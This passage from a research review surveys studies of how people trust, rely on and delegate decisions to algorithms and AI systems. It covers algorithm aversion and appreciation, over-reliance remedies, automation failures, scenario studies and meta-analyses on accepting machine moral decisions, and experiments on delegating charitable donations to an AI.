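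The form of control affected accuracy more than it affected acceptance. In the airline study, people who could overrule ten forecasts did no better than people who could make no changes, because some of their changes were large and bad. Allowing only small changes kept the final answers close to the model's, but it can also block useful corrections. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies, where experts' large adjustments to forecasts reduced error and their small ones did not help.

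In a fourth study, 818 people made ten forecasts under an assigned rule, saw their results, and then chose a rule for ten more. Of those who could adjust the model at first, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its forecasts. People with control also reacted less strongly to bad results. Only the group without control became significantly less satisfied and less confident after learning its score, although this group had performed slightly better.

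This last result is a concern for anyone who wants trust to follow reliability. In all four studies the model forecast better than the people, so anything that made them use it more also improved their forecasts. If a token right to adjust makes people more tolerant of errors in general, it would also keep them using a bad system. Partial control is a good remedy for under-reliance, but these studies give no evidence that it helps people tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

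### Why other experiments find that people prefer algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, appear to contradict the finding of algorithm aversion. Their participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

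Suppose someone guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives advice of 163, and settles on 153. The weight on advice is 10/20, or 50%. It ranges from 0% for someone who ignores the advice to 100% for someone who adopts it completely. Within each experiment, everyone received the same advice for a given question, an average of earlier participants' estimates, and only the label differed.

| Task | Participants | Weight when the label said "algorithm" | Weight when the label said other people |
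| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| A song's place in the charts | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| How attractive one stranger would find another | 286 | 38% | 26% |

In the photograph and attraction tasks, the gap was a little over 0.4 standard deviations, a small-to-medium effect. Logg and colleagues also showed the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, many of them experts on judgement. On average, these researchers wrongly predicted that people would favour the human advice, by a margin of 14 percentage points.

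Differences in experimental design explain much of the conflict. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Neither had Dietvorst's control groups, which also preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. The alternative to the algorithm matters too. Logg and colleagues reused Dietvorst's airline task with 403 people and gave them no information about past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own.

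That 66% is also higher than the 47% who chose the model in the airline study on adjustments when they could not change its forecasts. The two groups chose between the same kinds of forecast, but participants in the adjustment study had learned that the model missed by 4.3 ranks on average. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the number of forecasts and the pay, so this comparison is only suggestive. Telling people a system's average error may by itself make them less willing to use it, even when their own average error is larger.

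People can also prefer algorithmic advice and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one random participant, while the algorithm combined the estimates of 314. To be as accurate as possible, people should have given the single participant's advice a weight of about 50% and the algorithm's close to 100%. They actually gave them 24% and 34%, so they underweighted the algorithm's advice by more, even though they favoured it.

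Expertise reduced the effect. Logg and colleagues gave the same questions to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, and with algorithmic advice their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. This accuracy result rests on just three events, and the advice was badly wrong for one of them, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened. Field studies of professionals are better evidence of how they treat advice at work.

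### First impressions carry over to new tasks

Unlike a statistical model that only forecasts airline traffic, a chatbot can do many different tasks, such as correcting an essay and planning a holiday. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied what people conclude about such a system's ability at one task from its performance at another. They had 240 US adults do three tasks in random order, with ten questions in each. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer and the AI's, and then estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

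The researchers simulated the AI and fixed its accuracy in advance at 30% for spotting grammar errors, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about pictures. These accuracies differed enough that a sensible user would need a different level of trust for each task, but they do not measure what current models can do.

Participants' ratings of the AI partly carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated it at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished the picture questions expecting 85% accuracy would therefore start the grammar task with an estimate about 12 points higher than someone who had finished at 45%.

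Carry-over can be rational, although Biswas and colleagues treat any of it as a departure from rationality. Nobody had told participants that the AI's abilities were unrelated, and a system that plans trips badly may well be bad at other things. But a general impression can be wrong about a particular task. In Lee and See's terms, participants' trust had low functional specificity. When an institution delegates in stages, a system's good record at drafting letters may make staff too willing to let it approve payments.

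Within a task, people learned in the right direction but too slowly. The researchers compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would recommend:

ideal change = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 100 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n₀ measures how firmly the person held the original belief. The researchers estimated n₀ by asking people in advance how they would react to one right or one wrong answer. If someone starts at 60%, has an n₀ of 4, and sees the AI get its first answer wrong, the ideal change is (0 − 60) / (4 + 1), or −12 points, to 48%. On average, participants moved only about half as far as the ideal, which in this example would leave the belief at 54%. The main estimate uses fewer than half of the 7,200 rounds because many answers to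 the hypothetical questions failed quality checks, but less strict checks gave almost the same result.

This is compatible with the finding that people abandon a model soon after seeing it err, because the two studies measured different things. Biswas and colleagues measured beliefs about accuracy, while Dietvorst and colleagues mainly measured which forecaster people picked. A person's belief in a model's accuracy can fall by less than it should and still fall far enough to change their choice, especially if it started too high and they prefer their own judgement when the two seem about equally accurate.

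People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy also predicted whether they let it answer. The odds of doing so were about 21% higher when that belief was 10 points higher, and about 14% lower when self-confidence was 10 points higher. The 12 points of optimism carried over from the picture questions would therefore raise the odds of delegating a grammar question by about a quarter, even though the AI got most grammar questions wrong.

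### People are bad at choosing which cases to hand over

People who delegate when they feel unsure need to know when they are likely to be wrong. In 2022 Andreas Fügener and three colleagues tested this with an image-classification task. Performance improved when the AI chose which images to pass to a person, but not when people chose which images to pass to the AI. These people were not averse to the AI, and they sensibly tried to hand over the images they found hard, but they misjudged which images they would get wrong. This supports the learning-to-defer approach described earlier, in which the system decides which cases to hand over.

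Poor selection also helps to explain why people working with AI systems often get disappointing results. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The pairs tended to outperform both partners when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision, and results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something.

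Ana, in the earlier example, lost accuracy in the same way because she could not tell which answers to reject. But the average across the experiments does not show that human review is useless. Doing better together than the better partner would alone is a hard standard, and an institution may want a reviewer to prevent a few very harmful errors even if the total number of errors rises.

AI agents make selection harder because people have to judge a series of actions. In 2025 Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people use a language-model agent for six simulated everyday tasks of varying risk, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much users took part in each phase. The agent worked well when the plan was good and users stepped in where necessary during execution.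 But plans that merely looked plausible easily misled users. Approving a plan at the start is therefore a weak safeguard, especially if a later step spends money or cannot be undone.

### Which remedies reduce over-reliance

Designers often add explanations to an AI's answers, hoping people will notice when its reasoning is bad. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this by having people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. An explanation can persuade people without helping them catch errors if checking it takes as much effort as solving the problem.

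Explanations do help when they make errors easy to spot. In five studies from 2023 by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check, people followed fewer wrong answers. A fluent paragraph of reasons may not make review easier or more effective.

Displaying the AI's confidence is easier. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that a confidence score helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability in individual cases, but did not make their decisions more accurate. If people and the AI find the same cases difficult, knowing when to doubt the AI does not give people a better answer. A score also helps only if it is accurate, and people cannot use it to identify cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

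Another approach makes people think before they can accept an answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several such designs in an experiment with 199 people. One design required people to give their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, and another made them wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mostly helped people who already enjoyed demanding thought. They also add time to every decision, including the majority where the AI is right.

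This evidence favours forced thinking and easily checked explanations as remedies for over-reliance. Forced thinking takes time and strains goodwill, so it suits a few high-stakes decisions better than every refund. Partial control makes people use a system more, so an institution has to find out whether its staff rely on the system too much or too little before it picks a remedy. Biswas and colleagues suggest showing users a separate reliability record for each task, which would address the carry-over problem directly, but their experiment did not test it.

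### When reliable automation fails

A person who supervises an automated system may also have to take over when it breaks down. Researchers have pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation, where a higher degree means that the machine performs more of the four functions or performs one of them at a higher level. Routine performance improved with more automation (average rank correlation +0.51). But when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had worked with more automation tended to do worse (−0.34). Engineers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. People who worked with more automation also tended to be less aware of what was going on.

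The trade-off was sharpest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the experiments that included this change, the correlations were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure. This suggests that people stay better prepared if they still choose the action themselves. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, and the pooled analysis used only the order of the results, not their size, so an employer cannot use it to estimate how much performance would fall.

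Most of the pooled experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same effect among licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. They did not find the predicted drop in performance after failures, and the crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not properly tested the claim. Several of them had worked on the pooled analysis and were defending their own result, but a single experiment that finds no effect is weak evidence that none exists. It remains uncertain how far training and teamwork protect people from losing track of what an automated system is doing.

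Rare failures are especially hard to study in a laboratory. Suppose an AI agent makes a serious error once in 1,000 actions. An experiment with 240 people and 30 rounds each, like that of Biswas and colleagues, would produce about seven such errors, and nearly all participants would see none. Researchers therefore make their systems fail far more often, which gives participants a reason to stay alert. A 20-minute session cannot reproduce the situation of a worker who has watched an agent succeed for six months and has much less reason to check its next action.

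The stakes were also lower in these experiments than they are in medicine. Dietvorst's admissions forecasters could lose a bonus of up to $10, and Logg's participants mostly competed for a place in a raffle. A doctor who overrules a program may harm a patient, and one who follows it may have to defend that choice in court. Doctors might check more carefully than volunteers would, or might follow the program because that is easier to defend.

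## What people say they would accept: scenario experiments and surveys

Doctors have a say in whether to follow a program, but prisoners seeking parole and pedestrians in the path of a self-driving car usually have none, though they may object to a machine making the decision. To learn what the public would accept, researchers describe a decision, vary whether a person or a machine makes it, and ask participants what they think. This lets them study decisions they could not stage in a laboratory, such as a missile strike, but participants judge only a few sentences of text and have to imagine whatever the text leaves out.

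### Machines that decide about life and liberty

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies with paid online participants, usually about 240 per study. In most of them, each participant read about either a human or a machine decision-maker and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to decide.

| Decision | Human | Machine | Gap |
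| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |

In the driving study, the human driver's ratings averaged 1.6 standard deviations higher than the computer's. At that gap, a randomly chosen person who rated the human driver will have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who rated the computer about 87% of the time.

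In a study of 485 people, a good result did not remove the objection. Some participants read that the missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. This raised ratings of both the officer and the computer but did not significantly change the gap between them. A single success is weak evidence of reliability, though, so participants could have expected the computer to do worse next time.

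Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people think a moral decision requires a mind and that machines lack one. Participants in the parole study rated the ability of a computer or a human committee to think and plan, and to feel things such as compassion and guilt. The computer scored 2.73 out of 5 for thinking, against 3.88 for the committee, and 1.20 for feeling, against 3.70. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the gap in acceptability from about 1.6 points to about 0.6. In both surgery studies, the same adjustment left no statistically detectable gap.

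This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone who dislikes the idea of a computer granting parole may rate its mind low for that reason. A better test is to change how much the machine seems to feel. Bigman and Gray had 240 people listen to the surgery program introduce itself, either in a flat voice that denied having emotions or in an expressive voice that claimed to have them. The expressive version scored only 1.95 for feeling, compared with 1.14 for the flat one. It scored 2.43 for acceptability, compared with 2.29, a difference that could be due to chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with apparent feelings also unsettles people, which would cancel any gain. Or perhaps few participants believed the voice.

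People were more willing to accept the program when it only gave advice. When 100 people chose who should decide about the surgery, 4 chose the program, 32 chose the doctor alone and 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the program's recommendation.

Evidence that the program performed better also made people more willing to accept it, but only when they compared it directly with a doctor. When the doctor and the program both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the program, compared with 72% when the program's rate was 95%. In another version, each participant rated only one decision-maker after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, and a 95% success rate did not make the program significantly more acceptable. A patient who learns that a hospital program will decide on their operation is closer to this second situation, because they are not shown the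 two options side by side.

The success rate may also have changed what kind of decision participants thought they were judging. The surgery had a 5% chance of killing a child who would otherwise probably be paralysed for life, so the choice depends partly on how much worse death is than paralysis. When the text states that 95% of the program's decisions have "positive outcomes", someone else has already decided which outcomes count as good. The 72% who accepted the program may therefore have seen the decision as a technical one.

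### Subjective tasks, personal treatment and moral advice

In 2019 Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann proposed that people resist algorithms mainly for tasks that seem subjective. They ran four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two online field studies with over 56,000. In one field test, people clicked on a dating advertisement more often when it implied human advice, but the researchers did not find the same pattern for financial advertisements. The researchers could also make a task seem more objective, and participants then trusted and used algorithms more for it.

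A task can be subjective in this sense without being a decision about values. Choosing a film is a matter of taste, but the viewer will know by the end whether the choice was good. A parole decision weighs a prisoner's interests against those of possible victims, yet an official could present it as a calculation of risk. If people accept algorithms more readily for tasks that look objective, presenting parole this way could lead them to accept a program that also decides how to weigh those interests.

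In studies from 2019, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found that people were less willing to use medical care from an automated provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. They mainly feared that the machine would overlook what was unusual about them, and people who considered themselves more unusual resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the automated care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. In a 2020 reply, Mark Pezzo and Jason Beckstead argued that patients do prefer AI when it is better than the human. The two positions are compatible if people want personal treatment but will give it up for a large enough gain in accuracy.

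Advice is a less safe middle stage when the question is a moral one. In four studies that Simon Myers and Jim Everett reported in 2025, 2,604 participants read moral advice from a human or an AI adviser and trusted the AI less. They also trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, meaning it aimed at the greatest total benefit even if one person had to suffer, and they expected AI to reason this way. Even participants who agreed with the AI's advice expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser.

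In Lee and See's terms, people seem to doubt the AI adviser's purpose as well as its performance. A patient can check a surgical program's success rate, but a record of good advice on past dilemmas reassures only someone who already agrees with the values behind that advice.

### Scenarios that favour the human

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) object in *Beyond algorithm aversion* that many experiments describe the two decision-makers unequally or leave out how good each of them is. In Bigman and Gray's first surgery scenario, for example, the doctor was described as having a great capacity for both reasoning and compassion, while the program was "totally lacking in emotional compassion". Participants who preferred the doctor may simply have been responding to that description.

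Bigman and Gray anticipated part of this criticism. They repeated the missile study without mentioning compassion, and the gap shrank only from 1.28 to 1.12. The surgery study in which the child recovered also left compassion out. But the two options were still unequal without that description, because "Dr. Jones" implies medical school, a licence and someone to hold responsible, while "HealthComp" implies very little.

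Schaap and colleagues instead gave participants a table comparing a human expert with an algorithm. For each, it listed how good a result to expect and whether the participant would keep the final say. About 210 people in each experiment rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), with 4 as neutral.

| Imagined decision | Average preference | Effect of a better result from the algorithm | Effect of keeping the final say over the algorithm |
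| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investing in the stock market | 3.75 | +2.4 points (21% return instead of 3%) | +0.5 points |
| Choosing a date | 3.50 | +1.3 points (95% accuracy instead of 75%) | +1.7 points |

For investing, the average was not significantly different from neutral. For dating, people slightly preferred the human. But when only the algorithm left them the final say, the average rose to 5.55, and when only the human did, it fell to 2.22. On this personal question, participants would rather take advice from an algorithm than let a human expert choose for them. The apparent dislike of machines in other studies may partly be a dislike of handing over the decision to anyone.

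The identity of the decision-maker may still matter in other settings. A return seven times as high is hard to ignore, especially in a table with only two rows of facts, and neither scenario involved life or liberty. The experiments test what people would choose if they knew how well each option performed. Many people who face a real system don't know this, so their first reaction may be closer to the responses in scenarios that give less information.

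### Two averages of hundreds of results

Two meta-analyses combine the results of many earlier studies. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) covers 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) covers 440 results from 76,142 participants. Both express each result as Cohen's d, the difference between people's reactions to AI and to humans, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means that people preferred AI.

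Qin and colleagues argue that people prefer AI only when two conditions hold: it seems more capable than a human, and the task does not seem to need personal treatment. On average, the preference for AI was 0.27 when both conditions held and −0.50 otherwise. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates the four combinations. These are its figures after the removal of eight extreme results:

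| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI seems more capable than a human | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable than a human | −0.47 | −0.36 |

According to research described in MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or estimating a painting's age. They are reluctant to rely on it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, even though it does these at least as well as people, because they want treatment or advice that fits them. If people object that a system treats everyone alike, making it more accurate may therefore do little to persuade them to accept it.

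As MIT Sloan explains, separate coders, not the participants, rated each task for AI capability and the need for personal treatment. The result therefore shows which kinds of task people tend to hand over, but is weaker evidence about what any individual was thinking. Even where both conditions hold, the forecast for a single new study is uncertain, with 80% of new results expected to fall between −0.14 and +0.67, a range that includes mild aversion.

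Zehnle and colleagues found a small average effect of −0.21, which means that if one random person rates the AI and another rates the human, the human gets the higher rating about 56% of the time. According to the statistical output they posted online, the subgroups differ widely, and a new study could plausibly find anything from −1.20 to +0.78.

| Feature of the study | Average preference for AI |
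| --- | --- |
| Published 2015–2019 | −0.42 |
| Published from 2020 | −0.12 |
| AI with extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| AI with limited autonomy | −0.05 |
| AI performs worse than the human | −0.53 |
| AI performs as well | −0.23 |
| AI performs better | −0.11 |
| The human is an expert | −0.27 |
| The human is not an expert | +0.01 |
| Law and public safety | −0.45 |
| Operations and management | −0.12 |

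People hardly objected to systems with limited autonomy, which supports handing over authority in stages. The difference by expertise helps explain why Logg and colleagues found a preference for algorithms when the human advice came from ordinary participants. Zehnle and colleagues recorded no level of AI performance for 275 of the 440 results, which suggests that the complaint about missing information applies to much of this research.

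The two meta-analyses can both be right because an overall average depends on which tasks researchers study. Suppose preference is always +0.27 for tasks that meet both of Qin's conditions and −0.50 for all others. If 38% of the tasks meet both conditions, the average is 0.38 × 0.27 − 0.62 × 0.50, or about −0.21. For the average to rise from −0.42 to −0.12, that share would have to grow from about 10% to about 49%. Researchers might have started choosing more favourable tasks, but growth that large probably also means people came to see AI as more capable at the same tasks.

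Aversion to AI may not have fully disappeared. The newest publications in Zehnle's data are from 2023 and in Qin's from 2022, so most of the experiments took place before chatbots became widespread. In the studies from 2020 onwards, judgements of competence no longer favoured humans (+0.02), but feelings (−0.17) and behavioural responses (−0.19) still did. People can apparently consider a machine as competent as a person and still prefer the person.

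Zehnle and colleagues also report that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but the separate comparisons support this only weakly. Aversion was −0.14 in studies that measured behaviour and −0.23 in the rest. It was −0.16 with real incentives and −0.22 without. In field settings it was slightly stronger, at −0.25 compared with −0.21. None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 21 of the 440 results came from the field.

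The two analyses conflict on robots. Qin and colleagues found that where people preferred AI, the preference was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms. Zehnle and colleagues found that robots drew the most negative reactions, at −0.83, but from only 13 results.

Neither analysis gives much support to Castelo's distinction between subjective and objective tasks as a general rule. Zehnle and colleagues found aversion of −0.26 for subjective tasks and −0.19 for objective ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In the supplement to Qin's paper, 13 coders rated how much logic and how much emotion each of 93 decisions involved, and these ratings did not predict when people would prefer AI. Castelo and colleagues changed how they described a single task. Their result is better evidence that perceived objectivity matters than a comparison between studies that differ in dozens of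 ways. But the effect seems too weak to predict on its own which tasks people will hand over.

### Which everyday tasks people would hand over

Most of these scenarios concern a single decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked about AI agents that can carry out whole activities. It surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, between April and July 2026. Each person judged nine tasks drawn at random from 45, one from each area of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). They also said what they would pay for the service once.

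| Area | Average amount wanted (0–4) | Median one-time payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel | 2.40 | $5.00 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 |
| Learning | 2.26 | $10.00 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10.00 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10.00 |
| Work | 1.96 | $15.00 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 | $10.00 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10.00 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | $5.00 |

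Eight of the nine averages are close to 2, "a moderate amount", so the exact ranking matters less than the low score for mental health, where 31.8% wanted the AI to do nothing. The averages also hide disagreement. For personal finance, 17.0% wanted the AI to do everything and 18.7% wanted it to do nothing. Wanting more automation evidently didn't mean valuing it more highly, since people would pay most for help at work, where they wanted only a moderate amount of automation, and little for travel, where they wanted the most.

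Trust was the best predictor of how much people would hand over. With other factors held equal, someone who trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale wanted 0.47 points more automation. Willingness to let the AI lead added 0.20 per point, previous use of AI for the same task added 0.16, and expected savings added 0.07 per point. But people answered these questions about the same scenario within minutes, and wanting an AI to lead is close to wanting it to do more of the work. The figures are correlations between opinions and don't measure the effect of raising someone's trust.

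Some people resisted automation for reasons that better technology would not address. Those who worried that it would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it. The effect was small, at 0.08 points on the 0–4 scale for each point of worry, or about 0.3 points between no worry and extreme worry. Still, someone who enjoys planning a holiday has a reason to keep doing it even if an AI would plan it better.

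Privacy worries did not predict preferences once the model included trust and the other factors. Privacy may still matter. If people distrust an AI because they fear what it will do with their data, adjusting for trust removes that part of the effect.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation how the AI should do the task. Many wanted it to do much of the work while a person kept final authority. One wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". Of the 2,156 usable answers, 48.0% included a request for the AI to carry out the task itself, 66.2% included a request for it to assist, and 25.6% included both. Only 8.8% explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or a final decision. People may have taken their authority for granted, since they weren't asked about it directly, but the answers are weak evidence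 that most users would insist on an approval step.

The answers show why "how much should the AI do?" is too coarse a question, since someone can have an agent write an entire email and still decide whether to send it.

Workers express a similar wish to stay involved. In 2025 Yijia Shao and six colleagues asked workers in 104 US occupations how much automation they wanted for 844 tasks, and asked AI experts how much was technically feasible. Workers welcomed automation for 46% of the tasks. They most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half the tasks they wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary. The experts judged whether a task needed a human to succeed, while workers could also care about enjoying and keeping their jobs, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that workers were wrong about the technology.

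An earlier survey by Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan, from 2019, covered 100 tasks drawn from research, the media and daily life. They proposed that motivation, difficulty, risk and trust determine what people will delegate. They found that people rarely wanted AI to have full control and strongly preferred a human to lead with the machine helping. Of the four factors, trust was the most closely related to people's preferences, as it was in the 2026 survey. The two surveys' questions differed too much to show whether people became more willing to delegate between them.

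### From answers to behaviour

None of these surveys can show how many Americans hold a given view. In Wheeler's survey, for example, 62% of participants viewed AI positively and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. A 2025 Pew Research Center poll of US adults is a better guide to national opinion. Half of respondents were more concerned than excited about the role of AI in everyday life, and over half wanted more say in how it is used in their own lives. Most opposed any role for AI in matters such as religion and matchmaking, but they were more open to using it to analyse large amounts of data, for example to forecast the weather or develop medicines.

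People may also act differently from how they say they would. In 2023 Mark Himmelstein and David Budescu found that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice did not predict whether or how they used it. When Schaap and colleagues repeated their investment experiment with £1 of real money, keeping the final say no longer had a detectable effect on people's choices. Larger stakes could have the opposite effect. Experiments in which a choice has serious consequences for someone provide separate evidence.

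Answers to scenarios can still predict some behaviour well. In 2015 Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto compared survey experiments with real votes in Swiss towns that had once decided by referendum whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. Survey respondents judged descriptions of similar applicants. With the best survey design, the estimated effects of applicants' traits were on average within about two percentage points of the effects in the real votes. The voters had also judged strangers from a short written description, so the survey closely resembled the decision it was meant to predict.

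Most decisions about using AI are much less like a survey. A patient considering an AI diagnosis has symptoms, a waiting time and perhaps a doctor they trust. The person's role matters too. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who thinks a program can rank applications impersonally, while an applicant considers the same process very personal. Only the recruiter decides whether to use the program. The applicant may later complain or support a law against such programs. Scenario studies probably predict that reaction better than they predict how often recruiters will follow the program's ranking.

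## Experiments with real stakes: who hands over a moral decision

Survey participants face no consequences for saying that moral decisions belong to people. Economists have run experiments in which a moral decision sends real money to a charity or another participant. Some participants make the decision, some are affected by the result, and some judge the person who made it. How people feel about giving the decision to a machine depends a good deal on which role they have.

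### Handing over a donation

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked people to choose between two real donations. One was $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for a mosquito net to protect one child. The other was $7 to Helen Keller International, enough to give vitamin A to seven children. Participants had 20 seconds to choose, and doing nothing counted as choosing the net. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten.

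Before reaching that screen, participants could press a button to delegate the decision. Depending on their group, it then went to an AI or to another randomly chosen participant. Anyone who delegated would never learn which charity got the money.

The decision depended on values, and participants disagreed about it. Among students who chose for themselves which charity should receive money, 56% picked the vitamins. In a representative US sample, 65% picked the net.

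The first study had 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe. Some chose which charity would receive a donation (a gain), and others chose which of two donation vouchers to destroy (a loss). The second study used only the gain version, with representative samples of 894 Germans and 3,949 Americans. For some of them the donation was real, while others only said what they would do.

| Participants and version | Delegated when offered an AI | Delegated when offered a person |
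| --- | --- | --- |
| Students, gain | 17.7% | 4.5% |
| Students, loss | 16.2% | 9.0% |
| Germans and Americans, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Germans and Americans, hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

People delegated to the AI more often than to a person in every version. Across the gain and loss framings, 17% of students delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a person. The framing made no statistically significant difference. In the second study, the preference for the AI did not vary detectably with country, age, gender or ethnicity.

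Making the donation real increased delegation to the AI and reduced delegation to the person. The gap between them was 5 percentage points when the donation was hypothetical and 14 when it was real. Scenario studies may therefore underestimate how attractive delegating to an AI becomes when the decision is real.

Hüholt and Szech tested whether participants avoided delegating to a person because they didn't want to burden a stranger with the choice. In a sample of another 592 Americans, they told some participants that the other person had already decided and would not have to do anything more. This made little difference: 11.6% delegated to a person with that assurance and 11.0% without it, compared with 18.6% who delegated to the AI.

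These results look like the reverse of Bigman and Gray's, but Bigman and Gray's participants were judging who should decide, while these participants faced an uncomfortable decision themselves. The alternative to the AI was also a random stranger instead of a doctor or a parole board, and the meta-analyses found little aversion to AI when the human was not an expert. Even in the version where delegation to the AI was most common, about 70% of people kept the decision. The experiment shows that people find an AI a more attractive delegate than a stranger, but not that they want machines to make moral decisions.

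### Trust in the machine, or relief from the decision

People might delegate to an AI because they think it will choose well, or because they would rather not choose. The students' explanations suggest that trust was the more common reason. Of the 68 who delegated to the AI, 44% wrote that it would make a better decision. Only one of the 27 who delegated to a person gave that reason. Wanting to hand over responsibility came up in 19% of the explanations for delegating to the AI and 44% of those for delegating to a person.

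But the researchers had told participants nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was. The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated the same kind of people that most participants declined to rely on. Hüholt and Szech suspect that people convince themselves the AI is good because that gives them a respectable reason to avoid the choice.

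To test this, they asked everyone in the second study, including people who could delegate only to a person, to rate the AI's ability to make such decisions. Each person's score is the average of three ratings from 1 to 5. If people's opinions of AI are unbiased, their scores should not depend on whether a donation is real.

| Available delegate | Real donation | Hypothetical donation |
| --- | --- | --- |
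| AI | 2.81 | 2.63 |
| Person | 2.47 | 2.47 |

People's opinions of AI rose only in the group where a high opinion could serve as an excuse. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so existing attitudes are unlikely to explain the pattern. People in that group also rated the AI higher on its capacity to feel, but not to think.

The change was small, at 0.17 standard deviations, and even the highest average was below the neutral midpoint of 3. Another, more innocent explanation is that participants in the real version could reasonably have thought the AI was competent because the researchers were prepared to let it direct money meant to save children's lives. Participants in the hypothetical version had no such evidence. Participants also rated the AI after making their choice, so the test can't show that a better opinion led anyone to delegate.

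Other results from the second study are also consistent with a wish for relief. Of the people who found the choice very easy, 17% delegated, compared with 41% of those who found it very difficult. People who delegated felt less responsible than people who kept the decision, by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale when the delegate was a person and about 1.0 when it was an AI. But these are correlations, and people who feel little responsibility to begin with may be more willing to delegate. When participants in this study chose their reasons from a list, those who delegated a real decision to an AI cited responsibility about as often as those who delegated to a person. The difference in the students' written explanations came from only 95 people, so it is weak evidence that responsibility matters less with an AI.

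Trust is a less likely explanation in an experiment with ChatGPT. Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave each participant $10 to divide with a recipient. Participants could involve ChatGPT, which then carried out the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code. Involving ChatGPT made the session much longer, yet about 35% of participants did so, and they gave away significantly less money. In a control group, an ordinary computer program followed the same steps in place of ChatGPT, so mere distance from the recipient is unlikely to explain the result.

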